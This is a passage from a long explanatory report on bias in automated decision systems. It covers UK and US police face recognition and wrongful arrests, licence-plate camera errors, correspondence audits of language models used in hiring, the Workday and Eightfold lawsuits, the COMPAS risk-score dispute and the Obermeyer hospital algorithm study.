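A false positive in such a search puts someone already in the database at risk, because their photograph appears on the candidate list and they may become a suspect. It does not harm the person in the probe image, and may help them if they committed the crime. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for, so frequent errors in searches for Black women mainly endanger other Black women whom police have detained in the past.

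The number of people at risk in each group also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.7, if searches for people outside the database followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men, who made up 69% of the arrests, would be the largest group of wrong candidates, at 29%, although the algorithm is least likely to err in a search for one of them. Asian men would be 27% of wrong candidates despite making up 7% of arrests, and Black women 9% despite making up 1%. If police searched equally often for each group, Black women would be the largest group, at 37%.

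When a camera scans passers-by, the people it scans bear the risk of a mistake. Wilding and Boffey report that London police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after a camera wrongly identified him. In the US, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff followed, confronted and searched customers because of false matches, and one of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the commission noted more false positives in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

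### A safer threshold, and its reversal

Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that British police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of losing investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

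This fall does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points. If the police made a similar change, either many of the lost leads were false or genuine matches score much lower on security footage than on clear photographs. The documents, as reported, do not show which.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at the police setting the algorithm finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers check every result. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

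The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody in the other searches. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 2% of searches gave false positives, the rates were 1.5% for White subjects and 2.4% for Black subjects, a far smaller gap than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate. At a 5% overall rate, the rate for Black women rose to 9.1%, but the differences between ethnic groups were still small enough to be due to chance.

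Police can buy a much fairer algorithm. It may not stay free of errors on poor images or in a database a hundred times larger, and forces could again choose a lower threshold to get more leads. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in NIST's latest test of database searches, but that result does not establish how well the system performs on British security footage.

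### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represents some of the victims, reported that 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of "at least nine" as of March 2026.

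Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, named 14 people for the ACLU in April 2026. Police had arrested all of them by August 2025, so new arrests do not explain why the federation counted nine. The federation does not list its cases, so readers cannot check which ones it left out, but its count is close to older ones. The ACLU knew of at least seven cases in 2024, and the AI Incident Database cites a *Washington Post* count of at least eight from January 2025.

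Cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until 2026. Even the ACLU's count of 14 is a minimum. It leaves out Jason Vernau, who, according to the AI Incident Database, spent three days in a Miami jail in 2024 after a reported use of face recognition.

The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how one error can lead to another. The account comes from the ACLU, which is suing the police on his behalf, so it gives only one side, but prosecutors did drop the charges.

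The investigation began with grainy surveillance photographs of a man police suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Grother shows that very low resolution can produce high similarity scores between different people, so such images are risky to search with. A sheriff's office employee ran the photographs through a face recognition system, which returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match.

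Police then put Dillon's picture in a photo line-up, and a restaurant employee picked it out. This was not independent confirmation of the match. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and the other pictures had no such connection. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

Police also had evidence that pointed away from Dillon. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, Dillon had told officers he had never been to the city, and a search of number-plate camera records did not find his car near the restaurant. According to the ACLU, the police left all this out of their application for an arrest warrant. They arrested him in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to post bond.

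Several people could have stopped this process, but none did. The Federation of American Scientists gives general reasons not to rely on human checks: software tends to fail on images that people also find hard, people are worse at recognising faces of other races, and officers may trust a match too much. In Kimberlee Williams's case there was no line-up, and detectives relied on the match and their own impression that the two faces looked alike.

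### Why the cases give no rate and do not prove bias

Nobody knows the full number of wrongful arrests or the number of searches. The use of face recognition is often hidden from arrestees and defendants, according to POGO's *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking*, so some innocent people may never learn why police suspected them. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests in their first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but that total does not show how many of those people were innocent. The fifteen known wrongful arrests are consistent with either a very low error rate or many undiscovered errors.

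Most of the known victims are Black. Biased algorithms could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. NIST treats the number of false positives in each group as the product of how often police search for its members, how often the algorithm wrongly matches them, and how many of them are in the database. If police search more often for Black suspects, or if Black people are over-represented in mugshot collections, more Black people will appear as wrong candidates even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Witnesses and detectives may add errors too. Some victims are white, including Dillon, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes.

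Proving that bias caused a particular arrest would require access to the algorithm, database and threshold the police used, and a test of whether a less biased algorithm would have returned the same person. The laboratory results make it likely that bias contributed to the overall pattern. The arrests prove that false matches harm people, but they don't show how much of that harm equal error rates would prevent.

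Number-plate cameras, which don't compare faces, can also lead police to innocent people. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists at least 27 cases since 2018, drawn from news reports and court records. The institute later expanded the list to 36 entries. It is a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, and its collection has the same gaps as the ACLU's. Machine misreadings caused about a third of the errors in the cases it analysed. The rest occurred because officers entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output.

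One entry on the list includes the total number of alerts as well as the share that were wrong. Police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts over two years about cars that were supposedly stolen or linked to a felony, and in 71% of them the camera had misread the plate. The share of all plates that the cameras misread could be much lower. Few passing cars are stolen, so even rare misreadings can outnumber genuine hits, as in the welfare office example.

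A camera can confuse a zero with the letter O on a licence plate whatever the driver's race. In nearly two-thirds of the cases that the Institute for Justice analysed, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. In Morristown, Tennessee, confusing the two characters led police to hold two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car.

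## Do AI hiring tools discriminate between job applicants?

A rejected job applicant usually does not learn the reason or whether software played a part, and cannot see how the employer treated similar candidates. Researchers therefore run correspondence audits, in which they send in matched applications of their own. In a large audit of fourteen language models, the only model from 2023 favoured White and male names, while later models mostly favoured Black and female names by a small margin or showed no clear preference. There is much less evidence about the products that employers buy.

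### The human benchmark

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment on jobs advertised in Boston and Chicago, résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a much larger version published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the racial gap in that experiment as 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6. The lower figure comes from comparing applications for the same kind of job at the same employer.

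Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Lippens and colleagues of nearly all correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. It found that employers discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Most audits of language models test race and gender, so they leave out some of the groups that human employers treat worst.

### Software that learned from past hiring

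Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on a decade of its own résumé data. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), the tool learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon eventually abandoned the project. If a company has hired few women, software that learns from its records can treat signs of being a woman as signs of a poor candidate, even if nobody writes a rule against women.

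Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advert. The models favoured White-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, and favoured female-associated names in only 11%. Names associated with Black men fared worst. These percentages show how often the models favoured a group, but not how far down a shortlist any candidate would have fallen.

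### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues used the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to test models that eight companies released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of invented candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in their names, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time, so it could not compare the two in a pair.

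Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

In the table, a positive gap favours White names or men, and a negative gap favours Black names or women. Gaps marked "ns" (not significant) could easily be due to chance.

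| Model | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
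| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, and none clearly favoured White names. Testing many models makes a few false alarms likely. After a correction for this, the gap remains significant for seven models but not for Gemini and Grok, where it was small.

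The gender test covered thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, favouring men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, though Gemma's tiny gap is not statistically significant after the same correction.

Gao and colleagues suggest that one change in training may have shifted both the race and gender gaps, because models that favour Black names also tend to favour women. Their figures give this little support. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it disappears if GPT-3.5-turbo is left out. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for women but no clear preference by race.

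### How far the reversal holds

The claim that bias changed direction depends on a single 2023 model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of about that age, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average they were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, so a preference for women was not new in 2024. For race, Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable bias in a few models, but they object that its candidates also differed in education and experience. The audit of fourteen models is good evidence that newer models do not prefer White names in this kind of test, but much weaker evidence that older models generally did.

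Gao and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap in callback rates, 2.12 percentage points, exceeded the 1.6 points found among human employers. This comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because the model called back 91% of all candidates. At that rate, White-named candidates were only about 2% more likely than Black-named ones to get a callback, compared with 50% in the 2004 experiment. But the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

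US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. All the racial gaps in the audit pass this test, but Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap does not. The model called back roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of 0.79.

An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions for the two profiles in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Particular names may have affected the decisions, or the model's answers may vary a little even when the input is identical. Sending each profile twice under the same name would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

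The results also depend on how the test is set up. Gao and colleagues used one prompt, required a one-word answer and switched off the reasoning that some newer models would normally do first. In the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking models to explain their decisions cut the number of hires by 15% to 40%. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The candidates' names come from the lists in the two famous field experiments. The models' training data probably included material about those experiments, so a model may show less bias with these names than with less familiar ones.

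### Why other studies disagree

Some studies disagree about whether a model favours men or women because they test different decisions. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated men's pay $899 higher on average, although it favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that most models were more likely to hire women but offered them less money.

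The studies also differ in the cues they use. Keita and colleagues varied the description as well as the name, title and pronouns, using words such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When they gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimates of some models, but not all. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the pay gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which a real applicant could change.

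More realistic applications can produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic context to the hiring task and found that interview rates differed by up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. This gap is in the same direction as in most of the newer models, but is four times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured. Averages by race can also hide differences between men and women. In another experiment that Keita and colleagues describe, An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Gao and colleagues do not report their racial gap separately for men.

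Fewer studies have examined disability and age. Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when they added awards related to disability. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) varied signs of age, disability, sex, language and place of residence on invented résumés, then ranked them with software similar to commercial matching systems. Scores and shortlists stayed within the limits the researchers had set. Two other measures gave borderline results, but one of these results also appeared on the neutral résumés, which had no cue that could cause bias. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They tested only 100 candidates and five jobs, so they could easily have missed a gap of one or two points.

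A tool may also pass a bias test because it assesses applicants poorly. Software that gives every applicant seven out of ten, for example, treats all groups equally without assessing anyone. Webster tested eight AI platforms, first with matched résumés and then with résumés that did not fit the job. Several of the platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

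### Products in use

None of these audits followed real applicants through an employer's system. The best figures on real applicants come from a study by Kassir and colleagues, which Webster summarises. It covers about 400,000 candidates whom 26 employers assessed with 60 models from one hiring platform. Black candidates' selection rate was 93% of White candidates', and women's was 98% of men's, both well above the four-fifths threshold. However, the researchers are affiliated with the platform, and overall rates can look good even when one employer's are bad. Equal selection rates are also different from equal treatment of identical candidates, and people who disagree about fairness often disagree about which matters.

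Commercial hiring tools can also give arbitrary results without favouring any group. Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict an applicant's personality, and found that the predictions changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format.

### The Workday and Eightfold cases

The most important US lawsuit over AI hiring concerns Workday, which sells recruitment software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. A quick rejection suggests automation, but it could come from a simple rule rather than AI, such as one that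 excludes applicants without a required licence.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.

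On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs may sue under California law even if they live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff may also argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. Lin threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling does not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools assess only qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit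 Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman and colleagues describe a May 2026 order in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that attorney-client privilege protects the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted it to a regulator. Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which the plaintiffs must now seek from the employers.

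Workday now uses the lack of data as one of its main defences. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs described rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature, but also from nearly 500 that did not. If that is right, their rejections alone cannot show that the AI was to blame. These are only one side's arguments. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

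Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. The company's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly gave applicants a score from 0 to 5 for their likelihood of success, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that the law therefore entitled them to be told about the scores and to correct mistakes. The lawsuit does not allege bias, so the plaintiffs could win without anyone finding out whether the scores were fair.

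### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to select candidates. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, and the state comptroller examined the law's enforcement in December 2025. A legal duty to test could make results harder to keep secret, since Beeler's order depended partly on Workday having done its testing for legal advice and not having given the data to a regulator.

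The audits have not settled whether hiring tools discriminate. The law requires comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability, so a tool could pass an audit and still disadvantage older applicants like those in the Workday case. Comparing selection rates also cannot detect the problem Webster found, where a tool treats groups alike because it cannot judge résumés. Webster cites Sloane and colleagues' warning that auditors who check only for demographic balance risk "rubber-stamping" flawed systems.

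## What happened when courts, hospitals and welfare offices used risk scores?

A risk score is a number meant to show how likely a future event is, such as a new arrest, a large medical bill or a false benefit claim. The argument over these scores in American courts is about whether their mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants, whereas New York's hiring audits compare how often a tool selects people from each group. Most of the scores that courts use come from older statistical methods rather than modern AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and could identify only one working system that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

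### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial product that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used it to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of these scores through a public records request, then looked up who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* groups medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and gives these results:

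| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

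ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because its error rates differed by race. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled higher risk, while White defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. About 60% of those rated higher-risk were arrested again, whatever their race. ProPublica accepted that figure but maintained that the 40% of ratings that were wrong hurt Black defendants more.

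Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data and sided with Northpointe. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but ProPublica found that Black defendants were still three times as likely as White defendants to be false positives when only high scores counted. Their more serious objection is that the reoffending scale was designed for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial, but this applies to Broward County's use of the scale as much as to ProPublica's analysis.

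ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because it depends on the journalists' statistical model of how COMPAS treats age and past crimes, and the company has published little about its formula.

Both sides missed a mistake in the data. ProPublica meant to include only people whom it could follow for two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied this rule to people with no new arrest, but had kept 998 people who were arrested again and should have been excluded. Without them, the share with a new arrest falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for White defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new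 arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But the positive predictive value drops to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants, which means that around half of the people whom COMPAS rated higher risk had no new arrest.

The correction also affects a less famous criticism of COMPAS. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) compared the share of each group rated higher risk with the share who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's original data, COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk although 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of White defendants although 39% did. In Barenstein's corrected data, the figures are about 57% against 43% for Black defendants and 32% against 30% for White defendants. By this measure, COMPAS was roughly in line for White defendants and far too severe for Black defendants. However, the two shares need not match, because "higher risk" was never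 a prediction that every person with the label would reoffend.

A more recent reanalysis, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), looked at how long people went before reoffending. It detected no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods, which supports Northpointe's position. The paper suggests that housing, work and social support, which a score calculated the day after an arrest can't capture, may matter more as time passes.

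### Why both could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equation linking the two sides' figures to show that their standards of fairness conflict. The equation connects the four measures in the table above: the base rate (*p*), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* will have a new arrest, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.6, for example, each six correct flags come with four wrong ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

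FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has the same positive predictive value (0.6) and false negative rate (0.35) in two groups of 1,200 people each. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 600 people will have a new arrest. The score flags 390 of them and 260 of the 600 others, so the false positive rate is 43%. In group B the base rate is 40%, so 480 people will have a new arrest. The score flags 312 of them and 208 of the 720 others, so the false positive rate is 29%.

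Group A's false positive rate can be lowered to 29% only by giving up something else. If a flag still means a 60% chance of a new arrest, the score will miss 57% of the people in group A who are arrested again, instead of 35%. If the score still catches 65% of them, a flag will mean a 69% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B, so a judge who interprets flags the same way for both groups will misjudge the risk in one of them.

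The theorem holds for any method of scoring, including a human's guess. When base rates differ, no score can have equal predictive values and equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives. So Northpointe could not have fixed the gap that ProPublica found while keeping the property it defended. But the theorem does not show that the gap had to be as wide as 45% against 23%. COMPAS also had very different false negative rates for the two groups, which widened the gap.

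### Which kind of fairness?

A court cannot use mathematics to decide which fairness property it should want. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and illustrates how false positives affect defendants with a hypothetical rule that adds ten months to the sentence of everyone rated higher-risk. Among people who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than White defendants, because their false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher.

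*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, partly because the rate can improve without anyone being treated better. If police began arresting many harmless Black people for trivial offences, COMPAS would rate most of them low risk, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall. Northpointe's standard, that scores be accurate for each group, can fail too. A court could meet it by ignoring Black defendants' individual records and giving them all the group's average risk, but it would be treating people with clean records very badly.

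Both standards also take the arrest data as given. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the same behaviour is more likely to lead to a new arrest there, and the base rates of 51% and 39% would then overstate the real difference in offending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied causal methods to the COMPAS data. They report that models of this type add to the racial bias already in the records. They conclude that constraining a model to be fairer need not reduce the accuracy that matters, since accuracy at predicting biased arrests is not worth protecting. Their criticism of the usual measure is convincing. But they also point out that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, and without such data it is hard to confirm that a fairer model predicts crime any better.

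### What judges did with the scores

A biased score harms a defendant only if it changes a decision. The best evidence on this comes from the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested a different score, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet they made about as many false positives and false negatives as judges who did not see it, and this held across race and gender. Presumably, the judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway.

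Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after risk scores were introduced, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, judges often departed from sentencing recommendations based on risk scores, and when they did, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Human discretion therefore doesn't necessarily correct unfairness in a score, and may add to it.

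The evidence is mixed on whether risk scores do better than judges. In one simulation of bail decisions, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved if released. A study of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, found that it produced more false positives than judges did on their own. The COMPAS figures are strong evidence of unequal errors, but nobody has used them to calculate how many extra days Black defendants spent in jail.

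### The hospital algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the most influential study of a medical risk score, concerns engineers' choice of what the score should predict. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. The study examined one widely used product, with access to its inputs, its outputs and patients' later health. Researchers who study commercial systems seldom have all three.

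The software used a patient's predicted cost in the following year as a measure of illness, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In general they do, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting time off or transport, distrust of doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. When patients went without care, their costs were lower, so the software rated them as healthier than they were.

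"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health risk of populations" (2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which used software to help choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software excluded race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It was therefore fair by the kind of standard Northpointe used to defend its court risk scores, that people with the same score should have similar outcomes whatever their race. It failed that standard when the outcome was health instead of cost. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

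To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next patient in line was equally ill in either group. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The well-known 46.5% figure is an ideal that a new model would not necessarily achieve. When the researchers trained their own models, the top group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic illness. The group chosen by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted costs, so a hospital that cared only about money would have had a reason to prefer the cost model.

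Doctors made the final decision for many patients, so they could have corrected the problem, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among people with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have made it 29.2%.

The fix was fairly simple. NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation, reports that adding a prediction of chronic illness to the model reduced the bias by 84%. According to HealthExec's *How racial bias can sink an algorithm’s effectiveness*, the researchers worked unpaid to help improve the software and said that such biases are fixable. The study shows that a system in real use was passing over sicker Black patients, but not how much worse anyone's health became for lack of a place.

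Later evidence on similar tools is patchy. In 2020 the consultancy Milliman tested two of its own commercial risk scores on Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias under the definition it used. The result could still be right, since different models can behave differently. Such tools are now very common. A 2025 study by Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than those for clinical care, although Obermeyer and colleagues had found racial bias in a model used to identify high-risk patients.

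Predicting spending remains standard in the public sector too. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) explains that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses past spending to set its payments to private health plans, which exceed $450 billion a year. Cost is a more reasonable target here, because the payments are meant to cover costs. But if a group received too little care in the past, the formula will treat low spending on its members as normal. The 2025 study *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting a distorted target before anyone builds the full model. On health insurance data, the method needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify a fairer measure than cost.

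### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits and ordered many of them to repay sums they could not afford. Some lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The official inquiries attribute less of the scandal to an algorithm than people often do.

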